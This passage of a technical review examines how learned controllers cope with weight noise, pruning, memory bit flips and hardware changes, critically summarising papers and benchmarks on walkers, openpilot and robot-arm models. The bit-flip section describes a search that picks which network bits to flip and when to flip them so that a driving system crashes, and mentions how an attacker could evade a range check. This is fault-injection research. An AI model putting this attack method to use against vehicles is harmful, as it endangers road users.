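A simplified model from the same work shows why averaging helps. Each update moves a single weight towards its best value by a fraction η of the remaining distance and adds random noise of standard deviation η. The return collapses if the weight is more than a certain distance from the best value. When η and this distance are both 0.1, the weight is too far away after about two thirds of the updates. The running average with γ = 0.001 varies only about a tenth as much and is too far away after fewer than one in 100,000 updates.

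Averaging reduced the oscillations in every setup that Block and colleagues tried and never lowered performance. The oscillations were milder for some simulated bodies, including a humanoid, and hardly mattered for a simulated quadcopter. They also seemed less pronounced in reinforcement learning, where the controller trains on the results of its own mistakes.

A robustness test result for one saved version of an imitation-trained controller may not hold for the version saved a few updates later, or for the same version after its weights are rounded. The tests therefore have to use the exact weights that will run on the machine.

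### Can the landscape be fractal?

Block and colleagues describe the return around their controllers as a fractal landscape, which stays jagged however far one zooms in. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, work out when the landscape can literally be fractal. They analyze runs that never end, where a discount factor γ below 1 makes later costs count less.

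Suppose a small change makes two runs drift apart at a rate of e^(λt), where λ is known as the Lyapunov exponent. The gap grows by a factor of e^λ per step, while discounting shrinks the importance of each step by a factor of γ. If discounting wins, a small change in the weights has a roughly proportional effect on the total. If the gap grows faster, so that λ > −log γ, Wang and colleagues can guarantee only that the total changes by no more than a constant times

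(size of the weight change)^p, with p = −log γ / λ.

Here p is less than 1, so the total can change infinitely steeply. With γ = 0.99, a growth rate just over 1% per step is enough.

One of their examples shows the effect for a change in the starting state. A controller multiplies x by 1.1 at every step until x reaches 1, where it stays, and the cost of each step is the size of x. If x starts at exactly 0, the total cost is 0. If x starts at one millionth, it reaches 1 after 145 steps, and every step from then on has a cost of 1. With γ = 0.99, the total cost is then at least 23 out of a possible 100. Starting at one billionth still gives a total cost of more than 11. This plant isn't chaotic, since x just moves away from an unstable balance point.

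The theorem for changes in the weights only limits how rough the landscape can be, so it doesn't prove that every controller with diverging runs has a fractal landscape. Wang and colleagues also point out that the landscape is smooth if the run has a fixed length and the plant's equations are differentiable. Block and colleagues' runs had a fixed length of 1,000 steps, but a walker's equations may not be differentiable, because its motion changes abruptly when its feet hit the ground.

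A smooth landscape can be just as troublesome in practice. If errors grow by 1% per step, a run of 1,000 steps amplifies them about 21,000 times, so the return can look jagged at any spacing a tester would choose. In the invented lane keeper, errors shrink instead, and a small change in k1 or k2 only slightly alters how quickly the car returns to the centre.

### What a flat reward guarantees

A controller whose return is less sensitive to its weights might also tolerate other disturbances better. Lee and Yoon (2025) try to prove this for errors in the controller's commands in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*.

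Let R(θ) be the average return of a controller with weights θ. Lee and Yoon call a maximum θ* "E-flat" if

R(θ* + ε) = R(θ*) for every weight change ε of length at most E.

They conclude that the return also stays the same when a perturbation changes the controller's command by up to about ‖J‖·E. In this section, J is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives how much each component of the command changes per unit change in each weight. If ‖J‖ is 5 and the return stays the same for weight changes of up to E = 0.01, the controller should tolerate command errors of up to about 0.05.

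The argument assumes that the controller draws each command from a Gaussian distribution with a fixed spread and a mean μ(s) that depends on the state s. A small weight change ε shifts the mean by about Jε, a vector of length at most ‖J‖·E. Drawing a command from the shifted distribution is the same as drawing one from the original distribution and adding the shift. By assumption, the weight change does not affect the return, so the equivalent shift in the commands does not affect it either.

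The proof establishes less than the title suggests. The return of a real network is almost never exactly constant over a whole region of weights, and the calculation of the shift is accurate only for small changes. More seriously, the proof covers only command errors that some change in the weights could produce if it stayed the same for the whole run. The printed result also gives ‖J‖·E as an upper limit on the tolerated error, but a guarantee would need a lower limit.

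This leaves out some errors, as the lane keeper shows. Its command is zero when the car is centred and pointing straight ahead, so if the car starts there, changing the gains k1 and k2 has no effect and the return is perfectly flat in both. A constant steering error still moves the car off centre, which no change to the two gains could do.

If the steering command had a third weight, a constant b, changing b could reproduce the constant error. A weight change still couldn't reproduce an error that changes sign in time with the car's swing, which can do much more harm than a constant error of the same size.

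Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, relax the assumption of a constant return. They let it fall by up to L̂ within the flat region and assume instead that the reward changes smoothly with the action, with curvature at most β. The slope of the reward with respect to the action is then at most

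L̂/D + βD/2 + β·E‖Z‖,

where D is the radius of the flat region measured in actions and E‖Z‖ is the average size of the controller's random noise. But they take over an upper limit on D from Lee and Yoon, and a smaller D makes the first term larger, so the gap remains. They were also interested in language models, where a whole reply counts as a single action, so their result doesn't cover errors that build up over many steps.

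### From flat reward to a heavier robot

Lee and Yoon also argue that a flat reward should help when the machine's physics change. They call this link informal and support it with experiments.

PPO can be combined with sharpness-aware minimisation to find flatter maxima. Each update first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that harms the controller most. It then calculates the training gradient at that point and applies it to the original weights. This is a form of adversarial training in which the adversary changes the weights. In a simple navigation task, PPO alone steered through a narrow gap between two obstacles, while the combined method took a path with more room on both sides. A slight change to the weights or a slight error in the motion is enough to make the path through the gap fail.

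They then trained both versions on three simulated bodies, with five training runs each and 100 test episodes per run. The table gives the share of its undisturbed return that each controller kept under random command noise (standard deviation 0.2), a 20% heavier torso, or 12% less friction. The last column gives the largest curvature of the return with respect to the weights, so lower values mean a flatter maximum.

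| Body and training | Command noise | Heavier torso | Less friction | Largest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, ordinary | 31% | 80% | 101% | 15,193 |
| HalfCheetah, flatter | 76% | 95% | 100% | 276 |
| Hopper, ordinary | 46% | 48% | 51% | 131 |
| Hopper, flatter | 61% | 100% | 78% | 81 |
| Walker2d, ordinary | 12% | 16% | 95% | 7,240 |
| Walker2d, flatter | 40% | 102% | 101% | 272 |

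The flatter controllers kept more of their return in eight of the nine comparisons, and in the ninth neither controller's return dropped noticeably. They also had higher returns without any disturbance. These results are useful evidence for choosing between two training methods.

Curvature doesn't explain the results so well. The special training reduced it by a factor of 55 on HalfCheetah and by less than half on Hopper, yet performance with a heavier torso improved much more on Hopper. The ordinary Hopper controller had a flatter maximum than the specially trained HalfCheetah controller, but still lost half its return under a heavier load. Returns have different scales on different bodies, so comparing curvatures between them is only a rough check, but it shows that curvature isn't a general measure of robustness.

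Another explanation is that training with altered network weights led to a different gait, perhaps a more stable one, which produced both the flat maximum and the tolerance to extra weight. Lee and Yoon compare training methods, but researchers could test whether flatness has predictive value of its own by training many controllers with the same method and checking whether the flattest ones also cope best with changed physics.

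A flat maximum may not be necessary either. Lee and Yoon also tested RARL, which trains the controller against an adversary that pushes on the robot, and its controllers kept between 92% and 99% of their return with the heavier torso. They don't report how flat its maxima were. These results also need some caution because RARL's undisturbed return on HalfCheetah is 4,996 in the command-noise comparison and 6,561 in the mass comparison.

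The special training costs computing time and needs careful tuning. The printed times imply that each training iteration took 20% to 77% longer. On Hopper, changing the weights by a distance of 0.01 during training worked best, 0.005 brought little benefit, and 0.05 made training unstable. (A later passage nevertheless calls 0.05 the best value.)

### The direction of a weight change

How flat a maximum looks also depends on which weights the tester changes. *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) measured the curvature of the training loss for the reinforcement learning methods PPO and SAC on twelve simulated tasks. The loss curved strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest. The gradient lay mainly in those few directions, which changed slowly during training.

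Random weight noise therefore lies mostly outside the steep directions, where changing the weights has a large effect. If a network has 100,000 weights and 100 steep directions, a random change has on average 0.1% of its squared length in those directions, or about 3% of its length. A change along the training gradient would lie almost entirely in them.

This makes the published plots of reward landscapes hard to compare. Lee and Yoon plot theirs along random directions, while Block and colleagues use directions taken from training gradients, which probably makes their landscape look rougher. Random directions are a reasonable stand-in for rounding errors, and gradient directions for further training. However, the subspace experiments measured the training loss, and given Block and colleagues' results, the return may behave quite differently.

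### Training with noisy weights

Random weight changes can be useful during training even though they are a weak test. If z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every weight, the average return of the noisy controller is approximately

average of R(θ + σz) ≈ R(θ) + (σ²/2)·(sum of the curvatures in all directions).

At a maximum, the curvatures are negative or zero. A sharp peak has strongly negative ones, so training for this average favours flatter maxima.

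Evolution strategies optimise a controller's average return under random weight changes. They create many copies of the controller with different random changes, run each copy, and move the weights towards the changes that gave a higher return. Suppose one controller scores 100 but scores 0 if a certain weight changes by more than 0.01, and another scores 80 and tolerates changes of up to 1. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 in that weight, the first averages about 8 and the second 80, so the method favours the second. Averaging also smooths out abrupt changes in return as the weights vary, which makes training easier. Because the noise affects only the weights, this does not guarantee that the controller will tolerate a heavier load or a slippery floor.

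*Robust Policy Gradient Optimization through Parameter Perturbation in Reinforcement Learning* adds noise to the weights only when calculating updates, so the robot's behaviour doesn't become more erratic while it collects data. It reports faster training, higher returns and greater robustness than PPO on simulated control tasks, and derives a curvature term like the one above.

### Deleting weights by size

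Pruning sets chosen weights to zero. Ul Abdeen and Jin tested its effect on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d controllers, each a network with hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 neurons. They chose which weights to prune using three filters from earlier work on image classifiers. For a threshold α, the high-pass filter prunes weights with magnitude at most α, the low-pass filter prunes those with magnitude at least α, and the pulse-wave filter prunes only those in a narrow band around α.

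They scored each deletion by the change in return:

S = (return after deletion) − (return before deletion).

The deleted weights are called fragile if the score is clearly negative, robust if it is near zero, and antifragile if it is positive. The term "antifragile" may be misleading, because it describes weights that the controller performs better without, at least in the tested conditions. The labels apply to groups of weights deleted together, so they don't show what any single weight does.

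The high-pass filter sharply reduced the return at every threshold for all three bodies. The low-pass filter raised the return at some thresholds, for example between 2 and 4 on Hopper and Walker2d. The pulse-wave filter had mixed effects. On HalfCheetah, deleting weights of size about 0.3 to 1.1 raised the return, while deleting larger ones lowered it.

ul Abdeen and Jin conclude that the small weights are fragile and that some large ones are dispensable. But they spaced their thresholds evenly between the smallest and the largest weight, and most weights are close to zero. Even a low threshold therefore makes the high-pass filter delete most of the network, whereas a low-pass filter with a high threshold deletes only a few weights. It isn't surprising that a controller does badly without most of its connections. A fair comparison would delete the same number of small and large weights.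 For engineers who want to prune a controller, the useful experiment would be to delete the smallest 10%, 20% or 50% and measure the return each time, with and without retraining afterwards.

The gains from the low-pass filter are more interesting because people usually assume that large weights matter most. But many thresholds were tested, so some of the gains could be due to chance, and the useful range differed between bodies. An engineer would have to confirm the gains on new episodes and preferably on several trained networks.

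They also repeated the deletions while a one-step gradient attack changed the observations by ε = 2.0. The high-pass scores stayed strongly negative, and the low-pass filter still raised the return at some thresholds, though by slightly less than without the attack. Hopper's return under this attack was already near zero before any deletion, so its score had little room to fall, and a positive score may only mean that a failing controller failed a little later.

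The iterated attacks in the same study were probably weak, since the one-step attack did more damage than either. ul Abdeen and Jin attribute the difference partly to repeated clipping, which keeps the perturbation within its budget, but a step size that was too small could have had the same effect.

### One flipped bit

Rounding changes every weight slightly, while a memory fault usually changes one weight by an amount that depends on which bit flips. Cosmic radiation or a low supply voltage can flip a bit in main memory, and the altered weight then affects the processing of every camera frame until the computer reloads the network.

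A 32-bit number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Its value is

±(1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127).

A weight of 0.5 is stored with a fraction of zero and an exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first exponent bit adds 128 to the exponent and changes the weight to 2^127.

| Flipped bit | New value of a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
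| Second exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Last fraction bit | 0.5 plus about 6 × 10⁻⁸ |

Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, injected such faults into image classifiers. In the widely used ResNet-50, a single weight fault changed a correct label to a wrong one about 1.8% of the time, with no error message. Flips in the top exponent bit caused 99.8% of these silent errors. Trained weights are mostly close to zero, so this bit is almost always 0, and flipping it makes the weight enormous. Flips in the fraction bits caused no silent errors.

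A controller may be more sensitive to weight changes than a classifier. A classifier's label stays the same as long as the right class keeps the highest score, but any change in a steering network's output changes the steering angle, and the closed loop can amplify that change. The effect also depends on how many weights the network has. Flipping the sign of one of ResNet-50's millions of weights rarely has any effect, whereas flipping the sign of k1 in the two-weight lane keeper makes the car steer away from the centre. A car that started 0.1 m to one side would leave its lane in less than four seconds.

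Memory with error-correcting codes can repair a single flipped bit, but it needs extra hardware and usually can't repair several flips at once. Geissler and colleagues therefore tested a check inside the network. They recorded each layer's largest output on ordinary images, then checked whether its outputs on later images fell outside that range. Nearly all harmful weight faults produced such values. The program can then limit the value or set it to zero without retraining the network.

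### Choosing the bits and the moment

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, tested memory faults in a closed loop. They ran openpilot, the lane-centring system from the road-patch study, with its driving network in the CARLA simulator. The network has more than 53 billion possible locations for a double bit flip, too many to test them all.

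The search first estimates the importance of each weight w using (g·w)², where g is the gradient of the error in the predicted path. This favours large weights that strongly affect the error. Within the 100 most important weights, the search flips one candidate bit at a time and measures how far the predicted path moves on recorded drives. It looks for the largest forward shift to cause acceleration, or the largest sideways shift to cause steering. It keeps the flip that produces the largest shift, then repeats the process to find the second flip. The chosen bits were mostly exponent and sign bits.

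A second program determines when to activate the fault. It flips the bits that cause acceleration when the car is closing in on the vehicle ahead with little time to spare (2.5 seconds, for example). It flips the bits that cause steering towards a lane boundary when the car is near that boundary and moving fast enough.

Zhao and colleagues simulated 400 drives of up to a minute, 20 for each combination of four traffic scenarios and five types of fault. The car started at 35 mph, 50 m behind another vehicle. The comparison methods flipped two sign bits, either anywhere in the network or among the 20 or 50 most important weights.

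| Bits and moment | Following too closely | Leaving the lane | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random bits, random moment | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Top 20 weights, random moment | 3% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Searched bits, random moment | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Searched bits, chosen moment | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

Changing two well-chosen bits in the network was enough to cause a collision in most runs. Steering faults did the most damage. Faults that steered the car to the right made it leave its lane in every run, after 1.3 seconds on average.

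Choosing when to flip bits mattered much less than choosing which bits to flip. Choosing the time raised the share of runs with a forward collision by three percentage points and the share with a side collision by two, though hazards appeared after 3.6 seconds instead of 6.5. Zhao and colleagues write that it increased hazards and accidents for all methods, but for sign flips in the top 20 weights, it reduced the share of runs in which the car followed too closely from 3% to 1.5%.

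The main result is that the search finds 29.56 times as many hazards as the best comparison method. This ratio compares the sums of the two hazard columns, which are 118.25 for the full method and 4 for random sign flips in the top 20 weights. One of those 4 points is the rate at which the car leaves its lane without any fault, so the ratio depends heavily on a few runs.

The comparison also favors the search because it could flip exponent bits and the other methods couldn't, so some of the difference may come from the type of bit alone. A fairer test would flip random exponent bits in the same 100 weights. The experiment with random sign flips probably understates the danger of ordinary memory faults, because those can also flip exponent bits. A fault that flips two random bits of 32-bit weights hits at least one top exponent bit about 6% of the time.

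Newer versions of openpilot store their weights as 16-bit numbers. These have only five exponent bits, so flipping the top one turns 0.5 into 32,768, compared with about 10³⁸ for a 32-bit number. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on such a version in two of the scenarios, using faults meant to cause acceleration. The car followed too closely in 35% of runs and hit the vehicle ahead in 27.5%. A weight of 32,768 is evidently still large enough to do harm, but the newer network also has a different design, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the number format.

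All these percentages are for drives in which the fault has already happened. Estimating how many crashes memory faults cause on the road would also require knowing how often two bits flip in the relevant memory and how many of the possible pairs are as harmful as those the search found. Zhao and colleagues don't estimate either, and they don't describe a driver who takes over. An attentive driver would have had about five seconds, on average, before the collision.

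They chose double flips because standard error-correcting memory can detect them but can't repair them. A car with such memory could therefore warn the driver and reload the network. A range check like Geissler and colleagues' would probably also catch many of the exponent flips. An attacker who knew about the check could search only for flips that keep every layer's output within its usual range. Testing the check against such an attack would show how well it protects a controller.

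## Changing the machine, its physics and its mounting

A controller with intact weights can still fail because the machine around it has changed. For example, an arm may pick up a heavier tool, its camera may slip on the bracket, or a technician may bolt the arm to a different table. Researchers first studied these changes, called plant perturbations, on simulated walkers, because changing a walker's mass or friction only requires editing a few numbers.

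### Heavier bodies and pushing adversaries

In a mass-and-friction sweep, the tester trains a controller on the standard body, then makes the torso 10% or 20% heavier or the floor more slippery, and measures the return at each setting. Pattanaik and colleagues tested their walkers this way in 2017. The results are conveniently in physical units, but a sweep covers only the parameters the tester thought to change.

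Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tried to avoid having to list the parameters. They treated every difference between the simulator and the real machine as an extra force. For the mass of a single rigid body, this follows from Newton's second law. A force F accelerates a mass m by F/m, and if the mass is 20% greater, the acceleration is

F/(1.2m) = (F − F/6)/m.

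The heavier body moves as the original would if an opposing push cancelled a sixth of the force. A controller that copes with every opposing push of that size can therefore also cope with the extra mass.

During training, a second network observes the same state as the controller and pushes on the body at fixed points. Its reward is the negative of the controller's, so the controller μ and the adversary ν play a game with the value

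max over μ of min over ν of R(μ, ν),

where R is the expected return. Pinto and colleagues train the two in turn, holding one fixed while the other improves. The maximum push is the budget. If it is too large, the adversary always wins and the controller learns nothing useful.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 controllers per task from different random starts. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and a simulated swimmer, training with an adversary that pushed on the body gave a higher average return than ordinary training, even when nothing pushed on the body during the test. They also report that the controllers trained with the adversary tolerated changes in mass and friction better.

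The equivalence between forces and physical changes is less exact for a body with several joints. On Hopper, the adversary pushes only the foot, whereas extra torso mass acts at the torso, so a controller that tolerates one may not tolerate the other. The adversary can also push hardest when the foot lands, which no payload does, and the controller may move more slowly to guard against it. Forces can't reproduce a wrong sensor reading, because both networks receive the true state.

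Later work supports the basic idea of training a controller against an adversary that pushes the robot. In Lee and Yoon's tests, controllers trained this way coped well with a heavier torso, but so did controllers trained for a flat reward without any pushing. Strong adversaries can also reduce performance under ordinary conditions, and newer methods such as BAR-PPO use milder ones.

The machines have changed more than the training methods. The walkers receive exact joint angles and speeds, while a vision-language-action model (VLA) guides an arm mainly by camera. A loose camera bracket can therefore do as much harm as a heavy load, and tests that vary the robot's mass or apply adversarial pushes would not reveal the problem.

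### Eleven changes to one robot arm

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine VLAs on LIBERO, a standard set of 40 simulated tasks in which a Franka Panda arm moves household objects around a table. It kept each task's instruction, objects and definition of success, and changed only the robot's hardware and setup, in eleven ways at five severity levels each. The experiment ran 500 episodes per condition, 881,500 in total. One model, LingBot-VA, was available only for LIBERO's ten long tasks, so the pooled results cover the other eight models.

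| Change | Size at level 3 | Range over the five levels | Success at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene camera moved around the workspace | 20°, distance changed by a factor of 1.2 | 5° to 50°, factor of 1.05 to 1.6 | 0.448 |
| Scene camera turned in place | 10° | 2° to 25° | 0.596 |
| Robot base shifted and turned | 5 cm, 10° | 1 cm, 2° to 15 cm, 25° | 0.692 |
| Commands executed in a rotated frame | 10° | 2° to 25° | 0.752 |
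| Scene camera's field of view (normally 45°) | ±8° | ±2° to ±18° | 0.777 |
| Control rate (normally 20 Hz) | 50 Hz | 25, 10, 50, 5, 100 Hz | 0.786 |
| Table height | ±4 cm | ±1 to ±10 cm | 0.846 |
| Size of the gripper pads | ±15% | ±5% to ±25% | 0.846 |
| Wrist camera twisted and shifted | 4°, 10 mm | 1°, 2 mm to 15°, 30 mm | 0.890 |
| Commands too strong or too weak | ±20% | ±5% to ±50% | 0.908 |
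| Noise in the arm pose reported to the network | 10 mm, 2° | 2 mm, 0.5° to 50 mm, 8° | 0.931 |

Pooled over all the changes, the success rate fell from 0.932 on the standard setup to 0.914, 0.845, 0.767, 0.591 and 0.509 at levels 1 to 5. The steep drop at level 4 comes partly from the control rate, which doesn't get steadily harder from level to level. At level 4 the control rate is 5 Hz, and success was 0.153. Without the control-rate change, the pooled success rate at level 4 would be about 0.64.

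Moving the scene camera reduced performance the most at level 3, but the ranking depends on the sizes of the changes Cui and colleagues chose, since degrees of camera movement and centimetres of table height have no common scale. At level 5, the rotated command frame was slightly worse (0.279) than the moved camera (0.306).

They conclude that only the first level is harmless, because pooled success there stayed within 5% of normal. But this isn't true of every model. When the camera was moved by 5° and its distance changed by 5%, X-VLA's success on the ten tasks of the Object group fell from 0.978 to 0.376. That figure matters much more than the pooled one to an owner who knocks the camera while cleaning.

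The best model overall, π0.5, averaged 0.846 across the changes. It kept at least 80% success with the scene camera turned by up to 15° or moved by up to 10°, the base shifted by up to 5 cm, or the wrist camera twisted by up to 4°. On the long tasks, its lead at level 3 was too small to separate it from five other models.

The number of episodes makes these results look more precise than they are, because episodes of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, as in the lane-keeping runs on the same difficult road. At level 3, the pooled rate comes from 168,000 episodes. Cui and colleagues resampled whole tasks to account for this dependence and got a 95% interval of 0.742 to 0.789, about twelve times as wide as the interval of 0.765 to 0.769 they would have got if all episodes were independent.

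### Could any controller have succeeded?

A test of this kind is unfair if the change makes the task impossible. For the rotated command frame, Cui and colleagues replayed human demonstrations with the opposite rotation applied to every command. These replays succeeded 93% to 107% as often as ordinary replays, so a controller that knew about the fault could do the tasks. (Values above 100% are sampling noise, since each comparison used only 20 replays.)

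For the cameras, they checked whether the objects needed for the task stayed in view. In about 5% of the episodes with a changed camera, at least one such object was almost never visible to the scene camera. They counted these episodes, but these episodes can't explain the largest failures. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 0.23 at level 4 of camera movement, although every necessary object remained visible.

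Changing the gripper pads can make a task harder even when it remains possible. Worn pads did not lower the success rate of replayed demonstrations. Pads 25% larger than normal cut that rate to between 37% and 72% of normal, even though they reduced the gripper's 79 mm opening by only 2 mm. In one task, putting a mug into a microwave, the arm still grasped the mug but dropped it on the way. No model succeeded in more than 2 of the 22 episodes of this task with the largest pads.

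### Reported position and real position

Noise in the arm pose reported to the network had no measurable effect at level 3, where pooled success was 0.931. Two of the eight models, NORA and MolmoAct, don't use the reported pose, so noise in it can't affect them. Of the other six, five lost at most four percentage points even at the highest level, with errors of 5 cm and 8°. The sixth, X-VLA, fell from 0.976 to 0.777.

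To find out why most of the models were so robust, Cui and colleagues ran further tests on OpenVLA-OFT. When they replaced the reported pose with random values or froze it, the success rate on one group of tasks stayed at its normal 0.970. The network apparently gets the arm's position from images and makes little use of the reported pose. They then added the same noise to the pose used by the low-level controller, the conventional program that turns the network's commands into joint motion.

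| Noise in position | In the report to the network | In the low-level controller |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 0.982 | 0.990 |
| 5 mm | 0.970 | 0.980 |
| 10 mm | 0.972 | 0.890 |
| 20 mm | 0.960 | 0.470 |

Noise of 2 cm halved the success rate when it made the arm move wrongly, but had almost no effect when it only corrupted the network's input. A faulty joint sensor would usually do both, so the main benchmark understates the danger of such a fault. The second test used only one model and 100 episodes per noise level, but the drop in success rate to 0.470 is far too large to be due to chance.

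NORA kept its normal success rate even when its wrist camera was twisted by 15°, but this result needs the same caution because NORA doesn't use that camera. Such a controller is unaffected by faults in the wrist camera, but it also can't fall back on it if the scene camera fails.

### Increments and absolute poses

Most of the models output increments, such as "move the hand 1 cm to the right". X-VLA outputs absolute poses, which specify where the hand should be. This difference may explain why X-VLA was hardly affected by the rotated command frame, which simulates a miscalibration between camera and arm. Averaged over all five levels, X-VLA's success was 0.968, while OpenVLA-OFT scored 0.673 and even π0.5 only 0.751. On the Spatial tasks with a 25° rotation, X-VLA succeeded in 94.6% of episodes and OpenVLA-OFT in 24.2%.

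An invented example shows how the errors accumulate. The hand has to travel 20 cm, and the frame is rotated by θ = 10°. If the network issues a series of increments that add up to 20 cm, every one of them points 10° off course. The hand ends up

2 × 20 cm × sin(θ/2) ≈ 3.5 cm

from the target. No later increment contains any information about where the hand should have been by then.

With an absolute target, the low-level controller recalculates the remaining gap at every step and moves the hand along it. The rotation still sends each movement 10° off course, but the next one starts from the hand's actual position. If each step covers a share g of the gap, the gap shrinks by a factor of

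√(1 − 2g·cos θ + g²).

In one replayed sequence, the simulated arm completed about 17% of each requested movement per step (g = 0.17). At this value, each step multiplies the hand's remaining distance to the target by about 0.83, almost the same as without the rotation, and after 30 steps the hand is less than 1 mm from the target.

A network that outputs increments could also correct the error by recomputing its movement from a new image. But OpenVLA-OFT executes eight commands between images, and its training recordings may contain few examples of a hand that has drifted off course.

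X-VLA's advantage also depends on how Cui and colleagues define the fault, because they rotate the remaining movement and leave the target in the right place. If the miscalibration instead rotated the target by 10° around the robot's base, a hand reaching 50 cm out would settle 8.7 cm from the correct position, and recalculating the remaining movement would never fix the error. The absolute interface also did not visibly protect against camera changes. With the scene camera moved, X-VLA averaged 0.295, half of OpenVLA-OFT's 0.590.

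X-VLA also has different training data and executes longer sequences of commands, so Cui and colleagues treat the link to the interface as an association. In *StarVLA-α*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison by changing only the action format of one model. With the largest training sets, switching to increments or to movements relative to a reference frame changed the success rate by less than three percentage points on each of three benchmarks. Ordinary success rates are therefore of very little help in choosing an interface. Testing two such versions on LIBERO-RIG would show whether the interface itself protects against miscalibration.

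### Running at the wrong rate

Running at 5 Hz was the most damaging condition at level 4, although Cui and colleagues had predicted that the control rate would matter little. At the normal 20 Hz, the arm has only 50 ms to carry out each command and completes about 17% of the requested movement, so the networks learned to request larger movements than they needed. At 5 Hz, the arm has 200 ms and completes about 64%. In the sequence the researchers replayed, the hand travelled 17.4 cm at 5 Hz, compared with 4.8 cm at 20 Hz.

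The network also has to wait longer for a new image, since eight commands take 0.4 seconds at 20 Hz and 1.6 seconds at 5 Hz. To separate this effect from the shortage of steps, Cui and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT four times as much simulated time, which raised its success at 5 Hz from 10% to 21% of its normal rate. Giving it a new image every 0.4 seconds instead raised success to 80%, so most of the drop came from acting on old images. For π0.5, which normally takes a new image after five commands, extra time alone raised success from 50% to 80% of normal, and more frequent images raised it to 89%.

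Based on their proofs, Simchowitz and colleagues recommend networks that commit to several actions at a time, which can keep imitation errors from growing. But if the control rate drops, such a network moves the arm for longer without new observations.

Delaying every command by 400 ms was the most destructive change, cutting OpenVLA-OFT's success from 97% to 1% in a pilot study. Cui and colleagues left delay out of the final benchmark because software around the network can remove the problem by waiting until the arm has stopped and then taking a new image. That is reasonable for objects lying still on a table, but a car can't stop before every steering decision, so anyone who applies these results to vehicles should test delay too.

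### LIBERO-Plus and the models that followed

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered the same 40 tasks in seven ways: the scene camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting posture, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the layout of the objects and the amount of image noise. Only the camera viewpoint and the starting posture concern the robot itself.

They summarise the result as a fall from 95% success to below 30% under modest changes, but this describes the worst cases. Of the six models that succeeded in at least 94% of unaltered episodes, three fell below 30% when the camera changed. One of these three, π0, also fell to 6.6% when the arm started in a different posture. Some of the changes are also larger than "modest" suggests, as they double the camera's distance or move it within a cone of up to 75°. Changes of that size rarely happen by accident,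 though a customer who sets up the camera from scratch could easily make one.

Their final benchmark has 10,030 variants. The table gives success rates in percent. Three of the results were published in 2025 and two in 2026. The retrained network is a version of OpenVLA-OFT that Fei and colleagues trained further on more than 20,000 recordings with the same kinds of change.

| Kind of change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | The same, retrained | ABot-M0 | π0.5 |
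|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 13.8 | 55.6 | 92.8 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| Arm's starting posture | 6.0 | 21.7 | 30.3 | 60.8 | 76.6 |
| Instruction | 58.8 | 81.0 | 85.8 | 83.9 | 86.5 |
| Lighting | 85.0 | 92.7 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 96.1 |
| Background | 81.4 | 91.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 95.2 |
| Image noise | 79.0 | 78.6 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Object layout | 68.9 | 68.7 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 86.0 |
| All variants | 53.6 | 67.9 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 84.6 |

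Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the ABot-M0 result in *RoboSeed*. They trained the model on ordinary LIBERO recordings, with none of the altered tasks. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) list the π0.5 result in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, but took it from another paper. The π0.5 model dates from 2025, so the higher figure doesn't represent a year of progress.

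Camera viewpoint and starting posture are still the hardest changes for both models in the 2026 results, although both score far better than π0. Lighting and background now hardly matter. Ma and colleagues ran each variant only once, which is enough to estimate an overall average but not to tell whether the arm would succeed at a particular variant a second time.

Tsagkas and colleagues also report that moving the camera reduced their own small model's success rate from 88.6% to 9.8%, while changes in lighting, background and image noise each lowered it by less than two percentage points. The model locates the target object by its position in the image and learns which hand movement goes with each position. This relationship holds only for the camera position used in training. They suggest converting the location into three-dimensional coordinates fixed to the robot, but this would require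 depth measurements and camera calibration, and a miscalibration could cause new errors.

A second camera helps. Fei and colleagues found that when the camera was changed, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of episodes with its wrist camera and 16.8% without it. When they replaced the scene camera's image with a black frame, three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of episodes.

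The good results for reworded instructions are less reassuring than they seem. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on the Object tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero because the arm usually reached for the original object. The network had learned which object to pick up in each scene and mostly did not need the instruction, much as other models did not need the reported arm pose.

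### Training on altered cameras

Retraining raised OpenVLA-OFT's success under camera changes from 55.6% to 92.8%, but its success with a new starting posture rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Cui and colleagues later tested this retrained network, which they call OFT-Plus, on their eleven hardware changes. It did better than ordinary OpenVLA-OFT when the scene camera was moved (0.787 against 0.590), turned (0.867 against 0.701) or given a different field of view (0.922 against 0.874).

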